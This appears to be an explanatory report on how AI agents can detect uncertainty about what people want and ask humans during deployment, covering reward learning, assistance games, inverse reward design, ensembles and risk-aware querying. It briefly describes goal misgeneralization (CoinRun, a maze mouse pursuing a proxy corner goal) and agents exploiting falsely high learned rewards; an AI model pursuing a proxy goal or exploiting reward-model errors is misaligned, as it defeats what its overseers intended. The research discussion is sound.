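# Asking People During Deployment When an Agent Is Unsure What They Want

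## What does it mean for an agent to be unsure what people want?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Delivery robots, driverless cars, and AI assistants that book travel or edit files are all agents. Developers train agents to do what people want, but training can't cover every situation an agent will meet, so some questions about what people want remain open when the agent is deployed. Some agents can detect such a question while they work and ask a person. This method is based on a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high score.

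A *state* is the situation at one moment. For a delivery robot, it includes the robot's position, its battery charge and the objects around it. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left or waiting. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. A *reward function* scores outcomes by how good they are, and the best policy earns the highest total score over time. When an agent works for people, its reward function is its current estimate of what they want.

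Roboticists often write the reward function as a weighted sum. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the form R(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) lists measurable features of the state s, such as the tilt of a cup or its distance from a laptop, and θ holds one weight for each feature. Learning what people want then means learning the weights. The agent can't observe these weights directly, so it has to infer them from evidence such as demonstrations of the task, comparisons between two ways of doing it, or written rules. A *reward hypothesis* is one candidate reward function that fits all the evidence so far. An agent is unsure what people want when more than one reward hypothesis remains. "Unsure" describes what the agent's software stores and computes, and doesn't imply that the agent feels doubt.

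### Why the evidence fits many reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain observed behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the central difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward function of all zeros explains any behavior, because it makes every course of action equally good. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), infinitely many reward functions remain possible no matter how many demonstrations the expert gives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward function.

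Merker, Walker and Bobu give a more everyday example. A person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and the cup passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care a good deal but be unable to attend to three things at once. The demonstrations look the same either way, and a robot that assumes indifference will later carry coffee uncomfortably close to the laptop.

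Merker and colleagues assume that the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i and βᵢ is how closely they attended to it while teaching. The two numbers appear only as a product, so if the person paid no attention to the laptop, βᵢ for that feature is zero and every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

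In a comparison, a person looks at two trajectories (the sequences of states an agent passes through) and picks the better one. Each answer rules out the reward functions that would rank the pair the other way. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the remaining reward functions the feasible set. With several pieces of feedback, the feasible set is the overlap of the sets that each piece allows, so new feedback can shrink it but never enlarge it. It may never shrink to a single reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. For comparisons between complete trajectories, this includes the reward for every event that was unreachable in the training environment.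 If a robot's test yard held only grass and gravel, the answers to every possible comparison there would still leave the reward for ice undetermined.

Writing down what people want doesn't remove the uncertainty, because readers can interpret the same rule differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve language models answered, including five trained to comply with the same public rulebook, OpenAI's model spec. Those five gave sharply different responses in over 26,000 scenarios. Three models then read the complete rulebook and judged whether replies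 complied with it. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same wording. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be hard, so we can infer little about everyday use from these figures. The five models also differ in more than their reading of the rules. The disagreement among the judges is better evidence that readers interpret rules differently, because all three were interpreting an identical text.

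*Reward ambiguity* means that plausible reward hypotheses score the agent's options differently. Much of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every score in a reward function doesn't change which action the agent should choose. The troublesome kind is *decision-relevant ambiguity*, in which the hypotheses also favor different actions. Skalse and colleagues formalize the distinction: if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in the application at hand, the agent doesn't need to find the true one.

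This reassurance depends on the environment staying fixed, which it may not do once an agent is deployed. Skalse and colleagues also prove that when actions have different consequences in deployment than they had in training, a broad class of evidence leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained for exactly those actions. The proof assumes that the reward depends on the state an action leads to, so it does not apply to every system. But it does show how an ambiguity that made no difference in training can affect an agent's decisions in a new environment.

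### What is there, what will happen and what is wanted

An agent can be unsure about more than what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats three quantities as separate unknowns: the state of the environment when the agent arrives, how actions change that state, and the true reward function, which describes what people want.

An agent can be uncertain about what is there because its senses are limited. For example, a robot may be unable to tell whether a cup is empty. The planner in *Seeing is Believing* (2025) marks such facts as true, false or unknown, and it can choose some actions purely for the information they yield. An agent can also be uncertain about what will happen, such as whether its wheels will grip on wet leaves, and test runs reduce this uncertainty. But neither a better camera nor more test runs will reveal whether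 a garden's owner minds tire tracks. This is uncertainty about what people want, which the rest of this report covers.

Evidence about what people want has to come from people, though not always from what they say. Marklund and colleagues observe that past human activity may have improved the state of the world by human standards, which makes that state itself evidence of people's preferences. For example, a well-worn path around a lawn suggests that people don't want the lawn walked on.

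Marklund and colleagues assume that people could, in principle, specify their own preferences if they had enough time. On this view, a question about preferences always has an answer, and the only obstacle is the effort of working it out. They are describing the uncertainty of the agent's designer, though it is more commonly read as the agent's own. Their assumption is generous. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls human feedback "noisy, biased, expensive, and context-dependent", and a hasty answer may be all of these. A reply is better evidence than silence, but it can still be wrong.

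In a working machine, the three kinds of uncertainty are mixed together. For example, a robot that mistakes broken glass for gravel will score the glass wrongly even with a perfect account of what people want. Separating the three is still useful because their remedies differ: the robot can look again, run a test, or ask.

### The strip of red ground

Take a delivery robot that trained on grass, gravel and pavement. On the way to a customer it meets a strip of red ground, a surface it has never seen. It can cross the strip or go around. Crossing saves 4 units of reward against the detour, which counts as 0. Suppose that the camera reports the strip correctly, that the motors can handle it, and that the robot's software correctly predicts some wheel marks. What the robot lacks is any record of how much people would mind. Three reward hypotheses fit everything in its training:

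| Reward hypothesis | Score of the ground itself | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mildly bad | -2 | 0.3 |
| Ruinous | -50 | 0.1 |

The ground's score is added to the 4 units that crossing saves. The probabilities are part of the example and express how plausible each hypothesis is given the training. Real systems often have no such probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli, for example, work with only a set of candidates.

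The strip has a different reward under each of the three hypotheses, so there is reward ambiguity. Crossing the strip is still the best action under two of them, because the time saved outweighs a mild dislike. The detour is better only under the ruinous hypothesis. The ambiguity is therefore decision-relevant, but only because of a hypothesis that is probably false.

Developers have three ways to handle an open question like this one. One is to settle it before use by showing people a range of odd surfaces, including red ground, and training the robot on their answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) automates part of that work. The robot identifies the features that earlier teaching covered poorly, then asks the person to choose between two trajectories that differ on those features. In simulation, this approach beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when questions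 were few. However, the method starts from a list of candidate features, so the robot cannot ask about red ground if nobody put it on the list.

The robot can instead ask during use. It stops at the edge of the strip and sends a *query*, which asks a person what is wanted or asks them to choose the action. Here it might send a supervisor a photograph and ask whether to cross. The *trigger* is the test that determines whether to send a query. *Latency* is the time between sending the query and receiving a usable answer, and the *query budget* is the number or share of decisions on which the robot may ask. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar case in managing communication networks: when a system proposes to reroute traffic and it is uncertain whether the operator will approve, the system may do best to explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation.

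Finally, the robot can act cautiously without asking. It takes the detour, which is tolerable whichever hypothesis is true. Lazzati and Metelli's general rule is to find each option's loss under the reward function in the feasible set that is least favorable to it, then choose the option with the smallest such loss. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) used a similar rule to steer simulated robots around lava that their designer had forgotten to mention, and they concede that a robot built this way also avoids good surprises. In the red-ground example, the detour makes customers wait longer every day to avoid a strip that is most likely harmless. A detour can also serve as the *fallback*, which is what the agent does when it should ask but no answer is available in time.

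### Distribution shift, novelty and ensembles

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the range of situations in training and the range met in use. A robot experiences it when it trains in summer and works through the winter, or when it moves from a suburb to a harbor. Training data do little to constrain a learned reward function's outputs in situations outside the training range. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that neural networks can produce spuriously high rewards in such situations. For example, a network that has never processed an image of red ground will still output a score for one, and that score may be high without any basis in the training data.

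*Novelty* is a difference between the present situation and those the agent trained on. Distribution shift describes a whole period of use, while novelty describes a single moment, such as when the robot is at the edge of the strip. Most novelty is trivial. A parcel in an unfamiliar shade of green doesn't change how the robot should deliver it. *Reward-relevant novelty* changes which action people would want, and the red ground may be an example. An *out-of-distribution detector*, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data, would respond to the parcel and the ground in the same way because it measures only unfamiliarity. Missing a change that matters can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, as an agent did in the video game CoinRun.

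An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same data from different starting points, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. A standard reward model, a network that predicts how people would score an output, gives a single number. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that this number leaves out the uncertainty that comes from training on a finite sample. An ensemble can estimate some of that uncertainty. Its members must give roughly the same score when the training data determine the answer; otherwise, their different starting points lead to different scores. Five models trained on the delivery robot's data should agree about gravel but may well disagree about red ground. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes ensembling as the standard way to estimate this sort of uncertainty in deep neural networks.

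Reward models' scores can vary widely even on simple material. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten identically configured reward models on one dataset and got widely different scores for the same short answer about who created Superman. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data from two tasks, summarizing posts and replying helpfully, the accuracy of the 25 had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. This similarity concealed a disagreement, because two models with different initial training chose differently more than half the time when used to pick the best of 16 candidate outputs.

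Agreement is harder to interpret, because models that share data and design can share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles whose members all gave a high score to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user. Every member of the robot's ensemble could similarly give the red ground a good score by mistake, and the robot would drive across without asking.

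## Why leave some questions until the agent is in use?

A developer who wanted to settle everything in advance would first have to list the questions. Suppose a delivery robot's software describes each situation by yes-or-no features, such as wet ground, darkness or a child nearby. Ten such features make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 20 make 1,048,576. At half a minute per answer, one person working full time would need more than four years to cover every combination of 20 features, and a 21st feature would double the work.

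That count is too high if the reward function is a weighted sum, because 20 weights then cover every combination. But in a weighted sum, each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others. People may not mind a robot crossing wet ground or a dry sports field, but still object to it leaving tracks across a wet sports field. Allowing for every pair of features adds 190 weights, and every group of three adds another 1,140.

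Most of this effort would be wasted. A robot that made 50 deliveries a day and met a new combination each time would see 18,250 in a year, less than 2% of the million. In many of those cases, the answer wouldn't change its route.

Waiting also lets the agent use facts that nobody had at the design stage. The strip of red ground might be a clay tennis court that a club resurfaced this morning. A groundskeeper would know this, but a designer could not have learned it from looking at photographs of odd surfaces two years earlier. Newman (2024), in thesis work on robots that assist people, raises a related problem with preferences collected outside the real task. People report which solution they think they would prefer in an abstract situation, but they may prefer a different one once they are in it. Their preferences may also change as they work with the robot, and data gathered earlier can't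 capture that change.

### Learning and acting in one process

Rohin Shah and colleagues gave a more precise argument for waiting in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which compares two designs for a helpful agent. Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the argument on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL.

In *reward learning*, the agent has two separate parts. One gathers evidence and estimates the reward function, perhaps as a probability for each reward hypothesis. The other uses that estimate to choose the actions with the highest expected score, and by then the agent can no longer ask questions. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an ambitious version of this plan, which was to infer human values from a huge record of human behavior, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize them. Researchers saw many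 problems with the plan, and some of them proposed assistance games in 2016 as a partial remedy.

In *assistance*, a single process covers both learning what the user wants and acting on it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as a two-player game in which a user and an assistant act in a shared environment and have the same reward function, which the assistant is initially uncertain about. Asking a question is one of the actions the assistant can take, so it can ask at any point in a plan.

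Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, and the robot can't reach her. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right pie is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth 2, and each hour before the pie is ready subtracts 1 point. The crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and Alice gets home in an hour. The robot's best guess about the filling has a 40% chance of being right.

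| Plan | Expected value of the pie | Hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and bake | 5.2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then do everything | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then fill it | 10 | 2 | 8 |

A reward-learning agent could guess or wait. It couldn't start on the crust and ask later, because it finishes asking before it starts acting. The assistance agent can do the part that is right under every hypothesis and leave the rest undecided until it learns more. How much this helps depends on the task. If each filling needed its own crust, the robot could still make the crust for the most likely filling before Alice got home, but it would have to start again 60% of the time. Ignoring the wasted dough, its expected total would then be 7.4, only a little better than waiting.

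The single process also helps the agent avoid pointless questions. Shah imagines a new household robot that asks its owner when they like to eat dinner, what color they would paint the house, and where they would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three answers are part of the owner's reward function, and a module that only estimates rewards can't determine which of them will ever matter. To do that, the robot has to predict what it will be doing, and the acting module makes that prediction. An assistance agent can put off the question about aliens until their arrival seems likely. It can also learn without asking. If it sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learner could learn from the same observation, but it couldn't use what it learned until the next time somebody baked.

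The argument concerns ideal agents. Shah says on TalkRL that the paper sets out the mathematics and examines which agents are optimal for it, but doesn't cover how to build one. Theory on how an assistant could learn to play these games is still new. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they call the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, and their assistant observes only the human's actions. The pie example shows that good timing has value, but not that a real robot would get the timing right.

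### The case for asking first

Many questions are better asked beforehand. A designer can think about a hard case for a week, consult a lawyer and revise the answer, whereas a supervisor who gets a photograph from a robot blocking a pavement has perhaps a minute. Testing may then expose a wrong answer before it does any harm. One answer can serve every copy of the robot, and no one has to be on call, which matters when [many machines share a few supervisors]. Most importantly, the robot doesn't have to notice at the right moment that it should ask.

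Reddy, Dragan and colleagues built a method around this idea. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have a program invent behavior for a person to judge before any agent goes into use. It works in five steps:

1. The program takes random actions in a training environment, with no person involved, and learns a model of which situations occur and what follows from each action.
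2. It uses this model to compose an imaginary trajectory τ that maximizes J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J measures how useful a person's judgment would be, p is how realistic the model rates the trajectory, and λ sets the balance between the two.
3. A person labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. An ensemble of reward models trains on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied.
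5. An agent then plans its actions using the learned reward.

The program uses four versions of J. One favors trajectories on which the ensemble disagrees, and another favors trajectories unlike those already labeled. A third favors trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger. The fourth favors those with the highest predicted reward, because false positives turn up there. A false positive here is a neutral or unsafe state that the reward model classes as good, and an agent that maximizes the learned reward will seek it out.

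Reddy and colleagues tested for false positives in a simple navigation task with a goal region and a trap. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right toward the goal, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated that going further in that direction was also good. The method's first high-reward trajectories therefore ended in the upper-right corner. The simulated user labeled them neutral, which corrected the error. By the end, the model rarely classed a neutral or unsafe state as good, while reward models trained only on real trajectories from the training environment still made the original mistake. The method also learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained using only real trajectories failed 75% of the time.

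The experimental setup favored the method. The users were programs that labeled states using the true reward, and the test started the agent near a trap that real training trajectories rarely reached. When the test matched the training environment, the method did no better than its rivals and sometimes did worse. In a separate task on recognizing handwritten digits, the reward models' real training images covered only 5 to 9 and the test covered 0 to 4, but the model that generated images had trained on all ten digits. The method could therefore ask about the "new" digits, but it couldn't ask about something its image model had no way to generate, such as red ground.

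### Searching for revealing environments

Another approach lets the designer keep writing reward functions and looks for places where they fail. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the program select questions for the designer and learn from the designer's choices of reward function. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the program selects whole environments to show the designer. The designer writes a reward function that works in a few traffic scenes, and the program treats it as evidence about those scenes only. The program keeps a probability distribution over the true reward function and searches a large collection of other scenes for the one expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. The designer sees that scene, revises the reward function, and the search starts again.

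He and Dragan tried this with robotics experts and with simulated designers, on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The car's behavior in held-out test scenes improved faster with the targeted search than without it. They note that the method works best when the collection includes every scenario the car will meet in deployment. If deployment is drastically different, the car can still fail in ways nobody anticipated. They also describe reward design for many systems as never ending, because cars, for example, keep meeting road layouts and traffic situations that their engineers did not foresee.

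### Training where the goals come apart

Finding a revealing situation is not always enough, because an agent may see it too rarely in training to learn from it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a *proxy goal* that produces the right behavior in nearly all of training but the wrong behavior when the cheese is somewhere else.

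Suppose the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and a mouse can score at most 1 in any maze. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training maximizes the average score and always stops a little short of perfection, so it may produce that mouse. In deployment, where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse would fail in many mazes.

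Minimax-regret training changes which mazes the mouse practices on. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the mouse's actual score. A second program, the adversary, picks the mazes with the highest regret, and the mouse trains to minimize that regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse stops ignoring it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to optimal by this standard stays close to optimal under any mixture of the mazes the adversary can choose from.

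The experiments only partly matched the proof. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the right goal only when about 10% of its mazes separated the cheese from the corner, while 1% was enough with all the regret-based methods. But these methods failed when such mazes became rare enough, because most of their adversaries could only repeat or slightly edit mazes they had already encountered. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

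The approach also rests on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. Developers must be able to train in situations that separate the true goal from the proxy, and they must have a reliable reward signal there. The paper says other assumptions may be necessary if every situation available before deployment fits both goals equally well, and it points to work on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert. The need for a reliable reward is just as restrictive. Training can teach a mouse to care about cheese because someone has already decided that cheese is what counts, but nobody has decided whether the red ground counts.

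### Which questions can wait

Asking beforehand suits situations that developers can stage or simulate, especially when a mistake would be severe or the agent would have no time to wait for a reply, as when a car is about to hit something. Asking during use suits situations that developers can't foresee, and questions whose answers depend on the person and the day, such as which pie Alice wants. It also requires that somebody can answer, that the agent can safely pause or partly complete the task, and that the answer is [worth the interruption](#).

 

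Developers can ask some questions before release and leave others for the agent to ask during use. Before release, they can look for cases that would reveal what people want, ask people about them and train on the answers. They can then ship the agent with all the remaining reward hypotheses and their probabilities, instead of only the most likely one. The agent asks about those hypotheses during use, and developers use the answers in the next round of design. For the delivery robot, developers could show people 50 surfaces before release, record which ones remained in doubt, and add a clay court to the test yard after a groundskeeper has explained the first one the robot encounters.

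## How can an agent tell that its reward hypotheses disagree?

An agent can detect a disagreement only if it has more than one reward hypothesis, and most agents have just one. Their developers write a reward function or train a model that outputs a single score, and the agent treats that score as exact. Inverse reward design recovers other reward hypotheses that are consistent with what the developers built.

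### Treating the written reward as evidence

Like He and Dragan's driving method, the inverse reward design of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one only for the environments the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behavior in the training environment, where "good" means good by the intended reward. The robot works backward from this assumption:

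1. It computes how it would behave in the training environment if it followed the written reward.
2. It summarizes that behavior as average feature counts, such as the number of steps on grass.
3. For each candidate intended reward, it scores this behavior and compares it with the behavior that other written rewards would have produced.
4. It raises the probability of candidates under which the designer chose well and lowers the probability of the rest.

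In symbols, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

w is a candidate set of intended weights, one for each feature, w̃ is the set the designer wrote, and M is the training environment. P(w) is the *prior*, the probability of w before the robot considers the written reward, and the left-hand side is the *posterior*, its probability afterward. φ̃ holds the feature counts from step 2, so w·φ̃ is the score of the robot's training behavior if the designer intended w. β measures how reliably designers choose well, and at β = 0 the written reward carries no information. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward function the designer could have written, where φ holds the feature counts each would produce. Without division by Z(w), a candidate that gave high scores to all behavior would gain probability whatever the designer wrote.

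Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training yard has a ten-step gravel path and a six-step shortcut over grass. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward. The designer wrote a reward that sends the robot along the gravel, but could have written one that sends it over the grass. At first, the robot considers two intended rewards equally likely. One subtracts 2 more for each step on grass, and the other has no grass penalty. The gravel path scores -10 under both. The shortcut scores -18 with the grass penalty and -6 without it. With β = 0.5, the designer would write the gravel-path reward with probability 0.98 if the intended reward has the grass penalty and 0.12 if it doesn't. The robot can therefore conclude with probability 0.89 that people mind it driving on the grass.

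The example can also include a weight for red ground, which could be 0 or -50. Neither route crosses red ground, so its feature count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight is therefore always multiplied by zero, and the relative probabilities of 0 and -50 stay the same as in the prior. This holds even if the designer wrote a 0 for red ground, because a -50 would have produced the same behavior in the yard.

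Familiar features can cause the same problem. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, two sensors both identify the terrain correctly throughout training, so only the sum of their weights affects the robot's behavior there. The robot can't tell from this evidence how much weight belongs to each sensor. The reward hypotheses start to disagree when the robot reaches a surface that the two sensors classify differently.

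Each term in Z(w) requires the robot to solve a planning problem for a different written reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first uses a sample of possible written rewards. The second treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of the behavior it produces, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

A more serious limit is that the candidates must include something close to the intended reward. If the robot's only features were the amounts of red, green and blue in the camera image, probably no weighted sum of them would capture what people think of different terrains. A classifier can also hide the disagreement, because if it labels the red ground as gravel before the reward function is applied, every hypothesis will score that ground as gravel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used their posterior to plan cautious routes around lava,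 but they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to correcting badly written rewards.

### Drawing a usable set of hypotheses

The posterior covers infinitely many sets of weights, but an agent needs a finite list. For a linear reward, it can sample one with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. It starts with one set of weights, repeatedly proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the samples fall in each region in proportion to that region's probability. If a tenth of the sampled sets penalize red ground heavily, the probability that the true reward does so is about 0.1.

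This is usually impractical for all the weights in a large neural network, so developers train an ensemble and treat its members as hypotheses. However, the share of members that reach a conclusion may not match the probability that it is correct. Small ensembles can also miss a conclusion. If each member independently had a 10% chance of learning that red ground is ruinous, all five members of an ensemble would miss it 59% of the time. It would take 29 members to bring that below 5%, and real ensembles may need more because their members can make the same mistake.

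Five members also give a poor estimate of how widely the scores vary. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K - 1)), which is about 71% for five members. Reducing the error to 10% would require 201 members.

### Measuring disagreement on the red ground

The red ground scores 0, -2 and -50 under the three hypotheses, which have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean score is -5.6, and the standard deviation is about 14.8. Crossing saves 4 units, so the detour is better only under the hypothesis that scores the ground at -50.

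If the robot learns that the ruinous hypothesis is false, the other two have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. They still assign different rewards to the ground, but crossing beats the detour by 4 units under one and 2 units under the other, so the remaining reward ambiguity no longer affects the decision. The robot could still ask whether people mildly dislike tracks on red ground, but it would take the same route whatever the answer.

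The table compares four measures in this case and some variations. Regret is again the shortfall from the best available score. Its 95% *value-at-risk* is the smallest level that regret stays at or below with at least 95% probability.

| Situation | Standard deviation of the ground's score | Probability that the detour is better | Expected regret of crossing | 95% value-at-risk of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
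| Original example | 14.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 46 |
| Ruinous hypothesis removed | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing saves 60 units, not 4 | 14.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst score is -5, not -50 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The standard deviation is the easiest to compute, but it doesn't depend on the alternatives. It's the same whether crossing saves 4 units or 60, although in the second case every hypothesis recommends crossing. It can also be large when the models agree on how much better one action is than another. *RewardUQ* points out that training on comparisons determines only the differences between rewards, so each model can add its own constant to every score. One model might score crossing at 14 and the detour at 10, while another gives them -6 and -10. Their scores for crossing are 20 units apart, but both prefer it by 4. *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that keeps scores near zero. Subtracting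 the detour's score from the crossing's score within each model before comparing the models also removes the effect of the constants.

Counting the hypotheses under which another action is better excludes these harmless differences, but it doesn't measure how much a wrong choice matters. The probability that the detour is better is 0.1 whether the wrong choice would lose 46 units or 1.

Measures based on uncertainty about an expert's action can also mislead. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tested one in a simulated grid with an inescapable "jail" cell. Every action there is equally good, so the expert's choice is unpredictable even though there is nothing to learn. An agent that queried wherever this uncertainty was highest asked about the jail cell every time. Two methods that estimated how much information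 an answer would provide learned an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

Expected regret reflects both the decision and the stakes. The detour wastes 4 units if the ground is harmless and 2 if it is mildly bad, so its expected regret is 3.0. Crossing has an expected regret of 4.6, so the detour is better on average, even though crossing is best under hypotheses with 90% of the probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that when a model can pass decisions to an expert, the best rule depends on expected losses and does not simply defer wherever the model is most uncertain.

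An average can hide a rare disaster, so some methods use the tail of the distribution. But the result depends on where the tail begins. The value-at-risk of crossing is 46 at the 95% level but 0 at the 90% level, because the hypotheses under which crossing is best have a total probability of exactly 90%.

### Asking where the policy could lose most

A person who puts a vase in the middle of a table may want it in the center, anywhere on the table, or next to a particular cup. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use value-at-risk to decide which further demonstration a robot should request. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

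1. It samples reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far, using Markov chain Monte Carlo.
2. It takes the most probable reward function and computes the best policy for it.
3. For each state and each sampled reward function, it computes how much this policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward function.
4. It sorts the losses for each state and estimates their value-at-risk, typically at the 95% level.
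5. It asks the person what to do in the state with the highest value, adds the answer to the demonstrations and starts again.

The robot stops asking when the highest value-at-risk falls below a chosen threshold, such as 5% of the best policy's score.

Brown and colleagues first tested ActiveVaR in simulated 8-by-8 grids with 48 features. It reduced the policy's loss faster than random questions did, and faster than an earlier method of asking wherever the expert's action was most uncertain. In a second version, the robot showed a path of eight steps and the person marked the good and bad parts. The robot learned more from each question when it chose paths by expected information gain, but one round took about 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

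The advantage over random questions was small in these path tests. Brown and colleagues attribute this to almost any question being informative in those grids. They then built a grid with sparse features and rewards, where random questioning needed 3.45 times more demonstrations on average to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

ActiveVaR was also tested on a three-lane driving simulator, where a person gave demonstrations by keyboard. As the demonstrations accumulated, the questions moved toward rarer situations the earlier demonstrations hadn't covered. The test had no known true reward, so it couldn't measure how much the questions improved the driving.

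In the table-setting task, a robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon among other objects. It generated 50 random arrangements and asked about the one with the highest 95% value-at-risk, measured as the distance between its own placement and the person's. Over 100 trials with simulated demonstrators, it made smaller errors than a robot that asked about random arrangements. Its estimated bound on the error stayed above the actual worst error and tightened with more demonstrations. Brown and colleagues then checked the learned preferences on a physical robot.

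Bajgar and colleagues identify a weakness in ActiveVaR. The loss it assigns to a state includes losses from later decisions. Suppose an agent makes two decisions in a row and doesn't know which action is right in either. The first gains or loses 2 units, and the second 10. ActiveVaR asks about the first decision, because the loss it assigns there includes both. If later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, the answer leaves an expected loss of nearly 10 units, averaged over starting at either decision, whereas an answer about the second decision would leave 1.

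Bajgar and colleagues' alternative uses *immediate regret*, the loss from the current action assuming every later action is optimal. In a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting points, a version that also weighted states by how often the agent would visit them reached zero regret within 50 queries, while ActiveVaR did worse. Without the weighting, the method performed about as well as ActiveVaR. The two approaches were also roughly equal in a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere. Bajgar and colleagues still consider ActiveVaR a strong option.

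In both papers, the agent chooses its questions while a person is teaching it, when it can ask about any state. A deployed agent could run the same calculation for its current state only and ask a person if the result exceeded a threshold. Immediate regret suits this purpose better than ActiveVaR's value-at-risk. A delivery robot whose route crosses red ground would have a high value-at-risk as soon as it left the depot, but its immediate regret would stay low until it reached the last point where it could change route with little loss of reward.

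### Reward models for language

More recently, *RewardUQ* applies these ideas to language models, comparing four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two of them use ensembles. One attaches several small scoring networks to a single language model, and the other trains several sets of lightweight adjustments to it. A third method repeatedly switches off random parts of a single network and records how much its score changes.

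The remaining method, a Bayesian linear head, is close to the linear rewards used in robotics. The language model turns a prompt and reply into a list of numbers z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty is u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H combines a prior term with the differences between preferred and rejected replies in the training comparisons. H is large, and u small, in directions of z where those replies often differed. If they never differed in a direction, only the prior term remains and the weight is as uncertain as before training, which is also why the weight on red ground stays uncertain.

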